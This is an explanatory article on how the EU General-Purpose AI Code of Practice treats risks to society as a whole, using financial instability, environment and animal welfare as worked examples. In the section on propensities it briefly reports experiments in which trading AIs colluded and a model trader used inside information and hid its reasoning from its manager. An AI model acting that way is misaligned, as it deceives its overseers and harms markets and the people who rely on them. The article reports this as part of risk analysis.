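# Risks to society as a whole in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

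## What the phrase means in the AI Act and in the Code

"Risks to society as a whole" is the last of five types of risk in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025. The other four are risks to public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights. The Code concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. A company that makes one of the most advanced models and has signed the Code (a signatory) must look for "systemic risks", starting from these five types, before it puts a new model on the EU market.

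The phrase comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, where it is the last item in a list within a longer definition. The Act does not define the phrase itself, so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding words and from the examples that the Code's drafters tried in four successive versions.

### The models and the duty

Most general-purpose models fall outside the rules on systemic risk. The rules apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a class created by Article 51 of the Act (reproduced from the official consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models on record. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert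 from a panel of scientists, to place a model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may contest this presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that the model presents no systemic risk. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the class as the most advanced models of the moment, which at that time came from a handful of companies. In a statement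 that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years.

Article 55(1), which the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) quotes in full, gives providers of these models four duties. Three concern model evaluation, the reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The fourth, in point (b), gives "society as a whole" its practical importance. It obliges providers to assess "possible systemic risks at Union level" and what causes them, and to reduce those risks, whether they arise from developing, releasing or using a model. Because the duty covers "possible" risks, a provider cannot wait for harm to happen before it starts work.

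The Code is one way to carry out that duty, and no provider has to sign it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, adds that only harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) can give a provider a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. So a signatory could in principle follow the Code and still fall short of Article 55, which also binds providers that never signed. The Act's own definition of systemic risk therefore governs, and the Code's appendix elaborates on it.

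EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 and 55 and the definition of systemic risk as they were in 2024. The amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changes the Act's list of definitions only by rewording "safety component" and adding two definitions of company size. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaces only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The European Commission's web page *Article 51* uses the consolidated law of 27 July 2026 and marks amended passages. One recital of the amending act describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

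### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) packs several conditions into one sentence, and each of them can keep a risk out.

First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A harm that an older or weaker model could cause just as well does not qualify, however serious it is. The experts who chaired the drafting called this requirement the core of the definition. It also seems to demand more than a risk that grows with a model's capabilities, since Appendix 1.2 of the Code lists specificity as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk and such growth only as a contributing one. High-impact capabilities are those at the frontier, so an ability that only the best models had in 2025 may be common a year or two later. Read literally, the definition could then stop covering a risk even though the harm had not changed.

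The next phrase, "a significant impact on the Union market", leaves unclear what must have this impact. The sentence attributes the impact to "their reach", and the plural suggests models or capabilities, since "their" doesn't fit a single risk. The Code resolves the ambiguity in Appendix 1.2, where the risk has the impact.

The definition then gives two possible causes of the impact. One is the model's reach, roughly how many people and businesses use it. The other is negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on any of five things: "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Appendix 1.1 of the Code uses these five things as headings for its five types of risk. The Code lists reach among the contributing characteristics instead. This leaves a small gap, because under the Act's wording a risk could qualify as systemic through reach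 alone (if a great many firms depend on a model, for example) without belonging to any of the five types.

The last condition is that the thing in question "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the maker of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw in one model can recur in every product that contains the model. Here too the grammar leaves open what must be able to propagate, and the Code takes it to be the impact.

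Providers look for risks within the five types, but a risk they find there, such as a risk to society as a whole, is therefore systemic only if it also has the Code's three essential characteristics. It must be specific to frontier capabilities, affect the Union market significantly and be able to spread.

### Harm to society or harm to the market

The middle condition can be read in two ways, and the difference matters more for the fifth type of risk than for any other. In shortened form, the definition covers a risk *having a significant impact on the Union market due to negative effects on society as a whole*.

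On the first reading, the social harm is itself the impact. If a model damages society badly enough through products on sale in the EU, that damage counts as a significant impact on the Union market under the Act, and the provider need show nothing further. On this reading, the words "Union market" exclude harms that are slight or that fall wholly outside the EU.

The second reading takes "due to" literally, so the definition requires both a social harm and a market impact caused by that harm. A provider would have to trace a path from the model to the harm and then from the harm to trade, investment, prices or competition in the EU.

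A new model might make political deception so easy that voters in several member states stop believing election results, while businesses carry on as before. This could be a systemic risk on the first reading, but on the second it would count only if somebody showed that the loss of trust had disturbed the economy or foreseeably would. The second reading would also exclude suffering among animals that nobody trades, the loss of a habitat with no commercial use, and a slow transfer of political power to a few people under whom business prospers. The choice of reading makes no difference for a banking crisis, because the harm is itself the market impact.

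Several points favor the stricter reading. It is the more natural way to take the sentence, and it makes the word "market" matter to the sentence's meaning. It also suits a law based on the power to regulate the internal market. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council's copy of the amending act, cites that power, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as its legal basis. The final Code also lists significant impact on the Union market as a condition separate from the five types.

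But the stricter reading has odd results for public health and fundamental rights, which appear in the same list as society as a whole and depend on the same "due to". A model that caused discrimination against millions of people would count only once the discrimination had disturbed trade, which is hard to square with a law whose stated purpose includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Earlier drafts of the Code do not seem to follow the stricter reading either. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the condition simply as "Significant impact". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Article 3(65) in full, but explains those two words as harm with "large-scale negative effects" and does not mention the market. Only the final text includes the market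 in its own wording of the condition. This is probably a return to the statute's wording rather than a choice of the stricter reading, since the final Code cites Article 3(65) at that point, and it leaves the statute's ambiguity in place.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* also supports the first reading. Recitals explain an EU law and help readers interpret its articles, but cannot override them. This one gives examples of systemic risk: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It does not make any of these depend on a further effect on the market, and it lists democratic processes on equal terms with economic security. It ends with chain reactions that could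 affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", so a harm apparently need not touch the whole of the EU to be systemic.

Recital 110 does not mention the environment or animals. Its list is open ("include, but are not limited to"), so neither is excluded, but the case for including them is weaker than for democracy or the economy. The environment has some support in Article 1(1), on the purpose of the Act, which mentions environmental protection. Animals have no such support in Article 1(1), the definition or the recital, and the Act leaves open whether "society" includes them at all.

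The first reading seems better, given the recital and the other items listed alongside "society as a whole". Still, a provider that wants to assess fewer risks can defend the second using the Act's literal wording. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, wrote in a note in the Code's second draft that all providers, signatories or not, must apply the notion of systemic risk uniformly. It added that parts of the Code's list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

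### Four versions of the wording

The Code went through three drafts before the final text, and "society as a whole" appeared in a different place in each. All four versions have a fixed list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic and a looser set of other possible risks, but the phrase was never on the fixed list.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, had a fixed list of six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It then said that signatories "may identify" further systemic risks, and listed things that models might harm on a large scale. "Society as a whole" came last in that second list, after separate items such as democratic processes, environmental resources and economic stability, so it read like a catch-all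 for anything the drafters had left out.

The second draft followed on 19 December 2024. It cut the fixed list to five risks by merging the automation of AI research into a risk now called "loss of human oversight". Signatories now "commit to considering" the further risks, which is firmer than the earlier "may". The draft also widened "environmental resources" to "the environment and non-human welfare", which brought animals into the Code for the first time. It dropped "society as a whole" from the list of further risks, and the phrase remained only in a paraphrase of the Act's definition about a page earlier.

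The phrase became a heading in the third draft, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates to 11 March 2025. The drafters sorted the further risks under three headings, each with its own examples: public health, safety and public security; fundamental rights; and society as a whole. The examples under society as a whole were risks to the environment, non-human welfare, financial system stability and democratic processes, and the risk from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content. The drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the fixed list, which now had four entries, and made non-discrimination an example under fundamental rights. This is the only version that assigns particular examples to risks to society as a whole.

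The final text of July 2025 has five headings instead of three, in the same order as Article 3(65), with no examples under the individual headings. One list of examples for all five types follows. It keeps the third draft's examples, except that "economic security" replaces "financial system stability", and it adds public mental health and the concentration of power.

| Version | Place of "society as a whole" | Examples closest to it | What signatories do with them |
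|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Last item in a long list | Environmental resources, democratic processes, economic security, economic stability, human agency | "May identify" further risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only in the paraphrase of the Act's definition | Non-human welfare, the environment, democratic processes, economic stability, human agency | "Commit to considering" them |
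| Third draft, March 2025 | Heading with five examples of its own | Environment, non-human welfare, financial system stability, democratic processes, harmful content | Treat the heading as a type from which systemic risks may arise |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Bare heading, fifth of five | None assigned; the common pool includes democratic processes, concentration of power, economic security, non-human welfare and the environment | "Will draw upon" the pool when they list possible risks |

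The third draft classed environmental harm and animal welfare as risks to society as a whole, but the final Code does not do so explicitly. It pools the examples and leaves readers to match them with the five types of risk, which Samwald and colleagues call "distinct but in some cases overlapping". Non-human welfare almost certainly belongs under society as a whole, because it fits none of the other four headings. It is less clear whether the concentration of power belongs under society as a whole, fundamental rights or public security, and no earlier draft had placed it under any heading.

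The change from "financial system stability" to "economic security" returns the Code to the wording of recital 110. The new term is probably wider. A bank run would threaten economic security, but so might dependence on foreign suppliers, even if every bank stayed sound. If the new term is wider, financial instability is still in the pool, though it is no longer named.

The fixed list kept its four entries in the final Code, where they bear the name "specified systemic risks". Every signatory must assess them whatever its search under the five types turns up:

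- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to bring about attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible;
- harmful manipulation, where a model makes it possible to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

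The Code presents these four as derived from the five types. The last of the four overlaps with the fifth type in particular, because its description includes manipulation that could undermine democratic processes. A signatory must therefore always assess that threat to democracy. Other threats to democracy, such as the concentration of power, become systemic risks under the Code only if the signatory's own search identifies them as such.

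## How a provider must identify such a risk, with financial instability as the example

In its own search under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the signatory lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", analyses the nature and sources of each, and then decides which are systemic. It then adds the four specified systemic risks. It must repeat the search if it later has good reason to think the original assessment no longer holds.

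Financial instability is a useful example for these steps because central banks and supervisors have written about it at length and the Code lists "economic security" among its examples. Suppose that many European banks and investment funds use the same AI model, the banks to help decide on loans and the funds to help decide on trades. If the model misjudges a type of borrower or a piece of news, they all make the same mistake at the same time. One bank could probably absorb the loss, but fifty banks with the same loss might find nobody willing to lend to them or buy their assets.

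### Compiling the list

At this stage, a risk goes on the list if it could stem from the model and could be systemic, a test that is easy to meet. Signatories must also draw on the pool of examples, so a provider would struggle to justify leaving out economic security altogether.

Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to consider three kinds of information. The first is "model-independent information", meaning data and research that do not concern one particular model. Measure 3.1 suggests gathering this through methods such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of people affected by models. The second is what the signatory knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives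 that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whether they publish it or send it to the signatory.

The Code does not name financial authorities among these bodies. Unless the AI Office endorses or passes on their work, it counts as ordinary literature for a provider, but a literature review would find it quickly. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism, which they call "model uniformity". If many institutions rely on one model or data source, a flaw or a corrupted update could make them all fail together. Traditional stress tests, which look at what banks owe each other, would not capture this well. Weistroffer (2026) studied the subject for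 the European Central Bank (ECB) in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that institutions using the same technology can share a risk even when they use it for different tasks.

It is harder to establish how much banks and funds rely on such models. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a survey from spring 2023 in which most EU banks neither used AI nor planned to use it soon, but warn that the figures are probably out of date. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that firms still seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions. A year later, nearly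 nine in ten significant euro area banks used generative AI in some way, according to a speech by the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But only 5% of asset managers had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. None of these figures measures how many firms depend on the same model.

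Recital (g) of the Code invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that available data are not yet sufficient to assess fully. It says providers should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. A provider can therefore hardly leave out financial instability just because few funds let AI trade by itself today. It has to consider how the 5% is likely to change.

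Some financial risks from AI do not belong on the list. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that the valuations of AI-related companies depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. A crash in those shares could hurt European investors, but it would result from investors' beliefs about the industry, not from anything a particular model does.

### Analysing the risk's nature and sources

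A significant impact on the Union market is the easiest of the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2 to show for a banking crisis. The Code sets no threshold in euros for a "significant" impact, but heavy losses at many large banks would presumably be enough.

Propagation isn't difficult to show either, because every lending or trading product built on the model would carry the error into the banks that use it. Losses can then spread further when firms sell the same assets and push down prices, but this further spread happens in financial markets, outside the AI value chain.

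The provider must still determine whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. This is much harder, and the result may depend on it. Before deciding, the provider also considers six contributing characteristics. The Code doesn't weight them or require a minimum number, so they can strengthen or weaken a case but not settle it.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | When many banks and funds use one model |
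|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier | Unclear: better models may make fewer errors, but firms let them decide more |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Yes, almost by definition |
| High velocity | Harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond | Yes in trading; bad loans may take years to show |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Yes, through forced sales and bank runs |
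| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm lasts, or takes extraordinary effort to repair | Yes for a banking crisis; often not for a sudden fall in prices |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes: one faulty update could affect every user |

Automated trading is a weaker example of a risk to society as a whole than its speed suggests. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that in past "flash crashes" (sudden price falls in automated trading), prices recovered quickly and only a few institutions suffered. But they think AI could extend such crashes beyond high-frequency traders.

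Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, of which forecasting and autonomous operation matter most for financial instability. Ten are propensities, or ways a model tends to behave, such as performing unreliably or "colluding" with other AI models. The remaining 13 concern the model's configuration and circumstances, including the number of business users, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

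There is some experimental evidence on propensities. The Brussels Times reports that Lagarde cited two experiments. In one, trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. In the other, a model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. These results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur at a real fund. For a shared error in lending, by contrast, the main sources of risk are how many banks use the model and how closely they check its answers.

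### How two careful providers could disagree

Two providers with equally capable models and the same evidence could reach opposite answers at Measure 2.1(1)(c), the last step of the search, if they disagree about specificity.

A provider could argue that finance had this problem long before frontier models. Cecchetti and colleagues write that model monoculture "is not new", since everyone in finance learns the same theory from the same textbooks and four companies hold more than half the market for financial risk management systems. They also say that the sources of risk they identify are "not inherent to AI" and come from choices about how to deploy it. In the 2023 survey, the banks that did use AI relied mostly on older and simpler methods such as decision trees, random forests and regression. If a hundred banks bought the same regression model to score borrowers, they would share its errors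 too. The provider would conclude that the risk comes from a model's reach, which the Code treats only as a contributing characteristic, and would remove the risk from its list.

The other provider keeps the risk. It could answer that a credit-scoring formula can only score credit, while a frontier model can read news, company accounts and loan files and then act on them, so firms can use it for work they used to leave to people, whose judgments differed. The same model may support lending at one bank, fraud detection at another and portfolio management at a fund, which is the kind of common exposure the ECB study describes. Cecchetti and colleagues themselves say that AI may make herding worse. On this view, the correlation of judgments across many tasks is new, and only the most capable models make it possible.

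The disagreement depends largely on how each provider words the risk on its list. Old software can cause "correlated errors in credit scoring", but perhaps only recent models can cause "correlated decisions by autonomous trading agents". The Code does not say how narrowly to define a risk, so a provider can influence the answer before the analysis begins.

Recital (i) helps only a little with doubtful cases. It requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours keeping such cases. But when the doubt concerns Appendix 1, the recital refers signatories to the probability and severity of harm and to Article 3(65) of the Act, which contains the specificity requirement that caused the doubt. The recital also requires them to follow any guidance from the AI Office, which could resolve the doubt.

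A sensible test is to ask whether the danger would be about as great if the same banks used a model two years older. This test favours rejecting the risk for ordinary credit scoring and keeping it for agents that trade with little supervision.

### From scenarios to an estimate

For each risk that it keeps, the provider must develop scenarios under Measure 2.2, in appropriate number and detail. A lending scenario might begin with an update that makes the model too optimistic about small construction firms. Banks that use the model then lower their estimates of how likely these firms are to default. *Headwind or tailwind* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that banks use such estimates to decide whether to lend and to set credit limits, interest rates and provisions for losses. Banks with their own internal ratings also use them to calculate their capital requirements. The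 study is about how banks rate borrowers exposed to AI, but banks use default estimates in the same way however they are produced. In this scenario, the banks all lend too much, charge too little interest and hold too little capital at the same time, and they all discover the problem when the construction firms start to default.

The provider then gathers more information about the risk and tests the model. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, simulations and adversarial testing. For this risk, a provider could give twenty copies of the model the instructions that twenty different banks might use, show every copy the same old loan files, and count how often the copies make the same mistakes. Repeating the test with an older model would also give the provider some evidence on specificity. Measure 3.3 requires the provider to model the pathways from the flaw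 to the harm, building on its scenarios.

Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the risk. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or a pair of numbers in the form "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage". The figures in the following example are invented. Twenty banks each hold €25 billion of loans that they made on a model's advice. In any year a model has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw, which costs a bank 4% of those loans, or €1 billion.

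If each of the twenty banks uses a different model and the flaws are independent, the expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × €1 billion, or €1 billion a year. The chance that ten or more banks suffer in the same year is about one in 90 million. If all twenty use the same model, the expected loss is still €1 billion a year (0.05 × €20 billion), but there is a 5% chance that every bank loses €1 billion at the same time. Multiplying probability by damage therefore leaves out the danger of a shared model, which is that the losses occur together. Under the Code's format, readers can still see this danger as long as the provider reports probability and damage side by side.

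A less certain provider might put the chance of a flaw at 2–5% and the loss at 2–6% of the €500 billion in loans. In the Code's format, its estimate would be:

"2–5%" x "EUR 10–30 billion damage" (invented figures)

This estimate leaves out further losses from forced sales or a general cut in lending. It also assumes that all twenty banks rely on the model. If only five do, the damage falls to €2.5–7.5 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on how many banks rely on the model, which the provider may not know. The provider can count its business customers, but it may not know which decisions depend on the model, especially if the banks buy it as part of another company's software. Financial authorities may not know either. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few respondents collected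 data on market correlations that AI might cause. Measure 7.3 at least requires the provider to explain in the Model Report its assumptions about how the model is used.

Measure 3.5 may fill some of the gap after release. It requires providers to monitor their models, and the Code suggests doing so through user feedback, incident reports and frequent talks with affected stakeholders. A provider could use these to find out from banks how they use the model. In most cases, the provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the model.

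### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 is stricter for the specified systemic risks than for others. For a specified risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for cyber offence, for example, might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

Cyberattacks on banks fall under these stricter rules. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Every signatory must therefore assess this threat, even one that finds no systemic risk to society as a whole.

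For other systemic risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are "not suitable". Shared errors in finance are a plausible case, because the danger depends more on how many banks use a model than on what the model can do. A provider might accept the risk if no more than a certain share of EU lending depends on the model, or if differently configured copies rarely make the same mistakes. Such criteria fit the risk better than a capability tier, but they make it easier for a provider to be lenient. The Code requires them to be "appropriate" but does not expressly require them to be measurable. The provider also chooses the threshold, though it must justify its choice in its Framework and add a safety margin for uncertainty.

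The Code does not specify whether a 2–5% chance of losing €10–30 billion is acceptable. If the provider decides it is not, it must restrict or withhold the model or reduce the risk, and then repeat the assessment. For instance, it might release updates to a few banks at a time or forbid customers to make credit decisions without human review. Banks and their supervisors would have to do much of the remaining work to reduce the risk. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for AI adoption, which Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) describes as advice for senior managers.

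### What happens to a risk that the provider rejects

A provider that rejects financial instability at the identification stage needs no scenarios, estimate or acceptance criteria for that risk. Its Model Report must still describe how it searched for risks within the five types, so the AI Office can check that a search took place. But Measure 7.3 requires a justification only in connection with the systemic risks that the provider found, and does not expressly require a list of rejected risks with reasons. The AI Office can ask for more, because the Code also requires providers to keep track of key decisions in the assessment and to provide evidence of them on request.

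Rejecting the risk can also make a mistake harder to discover. The Code makes post-market monitoring part of the analysis of each identified systemic risk, so a provider that has dropped the risk has no specific duty to watch for correlated errors at banks. It must still keep track of serious incidents, and each new full assessment starts again from the list. But a loan book that slowly gets worse does not look like an AI incident, and the banks may not connect their losses with the model until they learn that their competitors have the same losses.

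## Testing the other examples: environment, non-human welfare, democracy and concentration of power

The only serious doubt about financial instability is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The same doubt applies to risks involving the environment, animals, democracy and the concentration of power. It is also doubtful whether some of these risks meet the conditions on market impact or spread along the value chain.

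Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read the specificity requirement. Under the narrowest, a kind of risk counts only if older models do not pose it at all. This would exclude almost everything, even cyberattacks, since older models can help with those too. Under the widest, it is enough that the most advanced models have the relevant ability, so ordinary text generation would count. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the law supports the middle reading, under which the probability and severity of harm, taken together, must be significantly higher with the most advanced models. The comparison with a model two years older, used above for banks, is a rough way to apply this test.

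The table applies the reading by degree to two cases for each example, on the assumption that serious harm to society in the EU counts as an impact on the Union market.

| Case | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the Union market? | Can spread across the value chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents help fishing fleets evade controls | Yes, if older models cannot | Yes, if fish stocks collapse | Yes |
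| A model's own use of electricity and water | Doubtful | Doubtful for a single model | Doubtful |
| AI agents run livestock farms almost alone | Yes | Only if "society" includes animals, or trade suffers | Yes |
| AI agents book bullfights and camel rides | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |
| Personalised deception of voters | Yes; already a specified systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of trust in news and shared facts | Unclear | Yes, if severe | Yes |
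| A government replaces officials and police with AI agents | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| A few AI companies dominate the economy | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

### Environment

Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) plans the routes of a trawler fleet, predicts where patrols will be and forges the catch records. A model two years older might manage one of these tasks but fail to combine them over a whole season. The harm would therefore be specific to frontier capabilities, and other companies could sell the same agent to other fleets. If a fish stock collapsed, trade would suffer too, so even a provider that only counts risks involving economic damage would have to include this one. The Code's list of risk sources allows for such cases, since it includes the vulnerability of the "ecological environment" that a model might affect.

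It is harder to decide whether a model's electricity and water consumption qualifies. Hacker and colleagues argue that it does. They write that consumption typically rises with model size and is disproportionately high for the most advanced models, especially "reasoning" models, which compute at length before they answer. They cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on climate damage to show the effect on the market. Recital 110 of the Act supports their argument because it describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities and reach, and energy use usually grows with both.

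But this shows only that frontier models consume more, and Article 3(65) requires a risk specific to their *capabilities*. Computation causes the consumption, and a better algorithm can deliver the same capabilities with less computation. A weak, badly designed model can also waste a great deal of it.

The provider also assesses one model at a time. The EU uses roughly 2,500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so a model that used one terawatt-hour (an invented figure) would account for 0.04% of the total, even if every data centre involved were in Europe. All models together might matter much more, but the Code does not require a provider to add its competitors' consumption to its own. Water use is even harder to fit under the Code, because shortages are local. A data centre in Arizona can strain the water supply there without affecting the EU.

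Energy and water use therefore probably fail the test, though a provider may still choose to assess them. *Expert Assessment* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of AI's systemic environmental impacts and says that an AI system's actual impact depends on the context, the model and the application. This is a reason to consider how people use a model as well as how much electricity it consumes.

Severity alone does not settle the matter, because a risk could be catastrophic without being specific to frontier capabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave five risks, including environmental harm, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years even if governments and companies took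 pragmatic countermeasures. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These estimates are averages of personal judgments.

The AI Act deals with energy mainly outside the rules on systemic risk. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) lists the provisions: Article 40(2) calls for standards on energy-efficient development, Article 95(2) encourages voluntary codes of conduct, and Annex XI requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". Nothing in the Act prevents the same harm from falling under both these provisions and the systemic risk rules, although one could infer that legislators wanted only information about energy use.

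Even the duty to document energy use is in dispute. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the Code's exemption for missing energy data violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had replied that it could only judge the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*).

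European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman cannot bind the Commission, and the complaint was about documentation, not about whether energy use is a systemic risk.

Better data may come from work by the Commission, which has consulted companies on how to measure energy use in both training and everyday operation (Digital Watch, *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*). For now, outsiders can check little. In September 2026, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports complained that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*).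 Its complaint relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

### Non-human welfare

The Code names non-human welfare without defining it. The term most obviously refers to animals. Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient and requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare in several policy areas, including the internal market, on which the AI Act is based. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) also applies the Code's phrase to animals, and calls it one of the first explicit mentions of non-human welfare in a major AI governance framework.

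Read literally, "non-human welfare" could also include the welfare of AI systems, if things can go well or badly for any of them. Saeri and colleagues treated AI welfare as a risk in its own right, but their severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems or animals. They told the experts to adapt the scale's column on human and civil rights for AI systems, which the experts found difficult.

Non-human welfare could also include the welfare of AI systems. If only very sophisticated systems can suffer, their suffering would be more specific to frontier capabilities than almost any harm to animals, and every product built on the model would add to it. But a provider can reasonably start with animals, because the EU treaties already accept that animals have a welfare, while it is an open question whether any AI system does.

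The market-impact requirement is hard to meet for harm to animals unless their suffering counts as harm to society. Hacker and colleagues argue that law constructs the Union market and that fundamental rights are part of that construction, so the market is more than buying and selling. They do not extend this argument to animals, but doing so could offer a way round the problem, since EU market law includes welfare rules for farming, transport and slaughter.

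Livestock farming is a fairly easy case. An AI agent might control feed, ventilation and medicine in thousands of chicken barns, with instructions to produce meat as cheaply as possible. Older software can run a fan, but only a much more capable model could replace the worker who walks through the barn and notices that the birds are lame. If the model gives too little weight to lameness, it does so in every barn at once. If disease followed and disrupted trade, the risk would meet the market condition however that condition is interpreted.

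Researchers have mostly measured smaller harms, such as those in everyday bookings. Brazilek and colleagues gave ten models a travel agent's tools and asked them to book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Each of the 13 scenarios offered six to eight options, at least one of which exploited animals. In one scenario, a customer wanted an authentic local spectacle in Seville, and the model could choose a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five harmless outings such as a flamenco show. The researchers varied prices, ratings and the order of the options, and recorded 156 choices per model.

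A model that picked at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%. When the models' standing instructions said the travel company cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

The low scores may reflect an effort to please the customer rather than indifference to animals, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request best. A human travel agent might choose it too, but the study has no human comparison yet.

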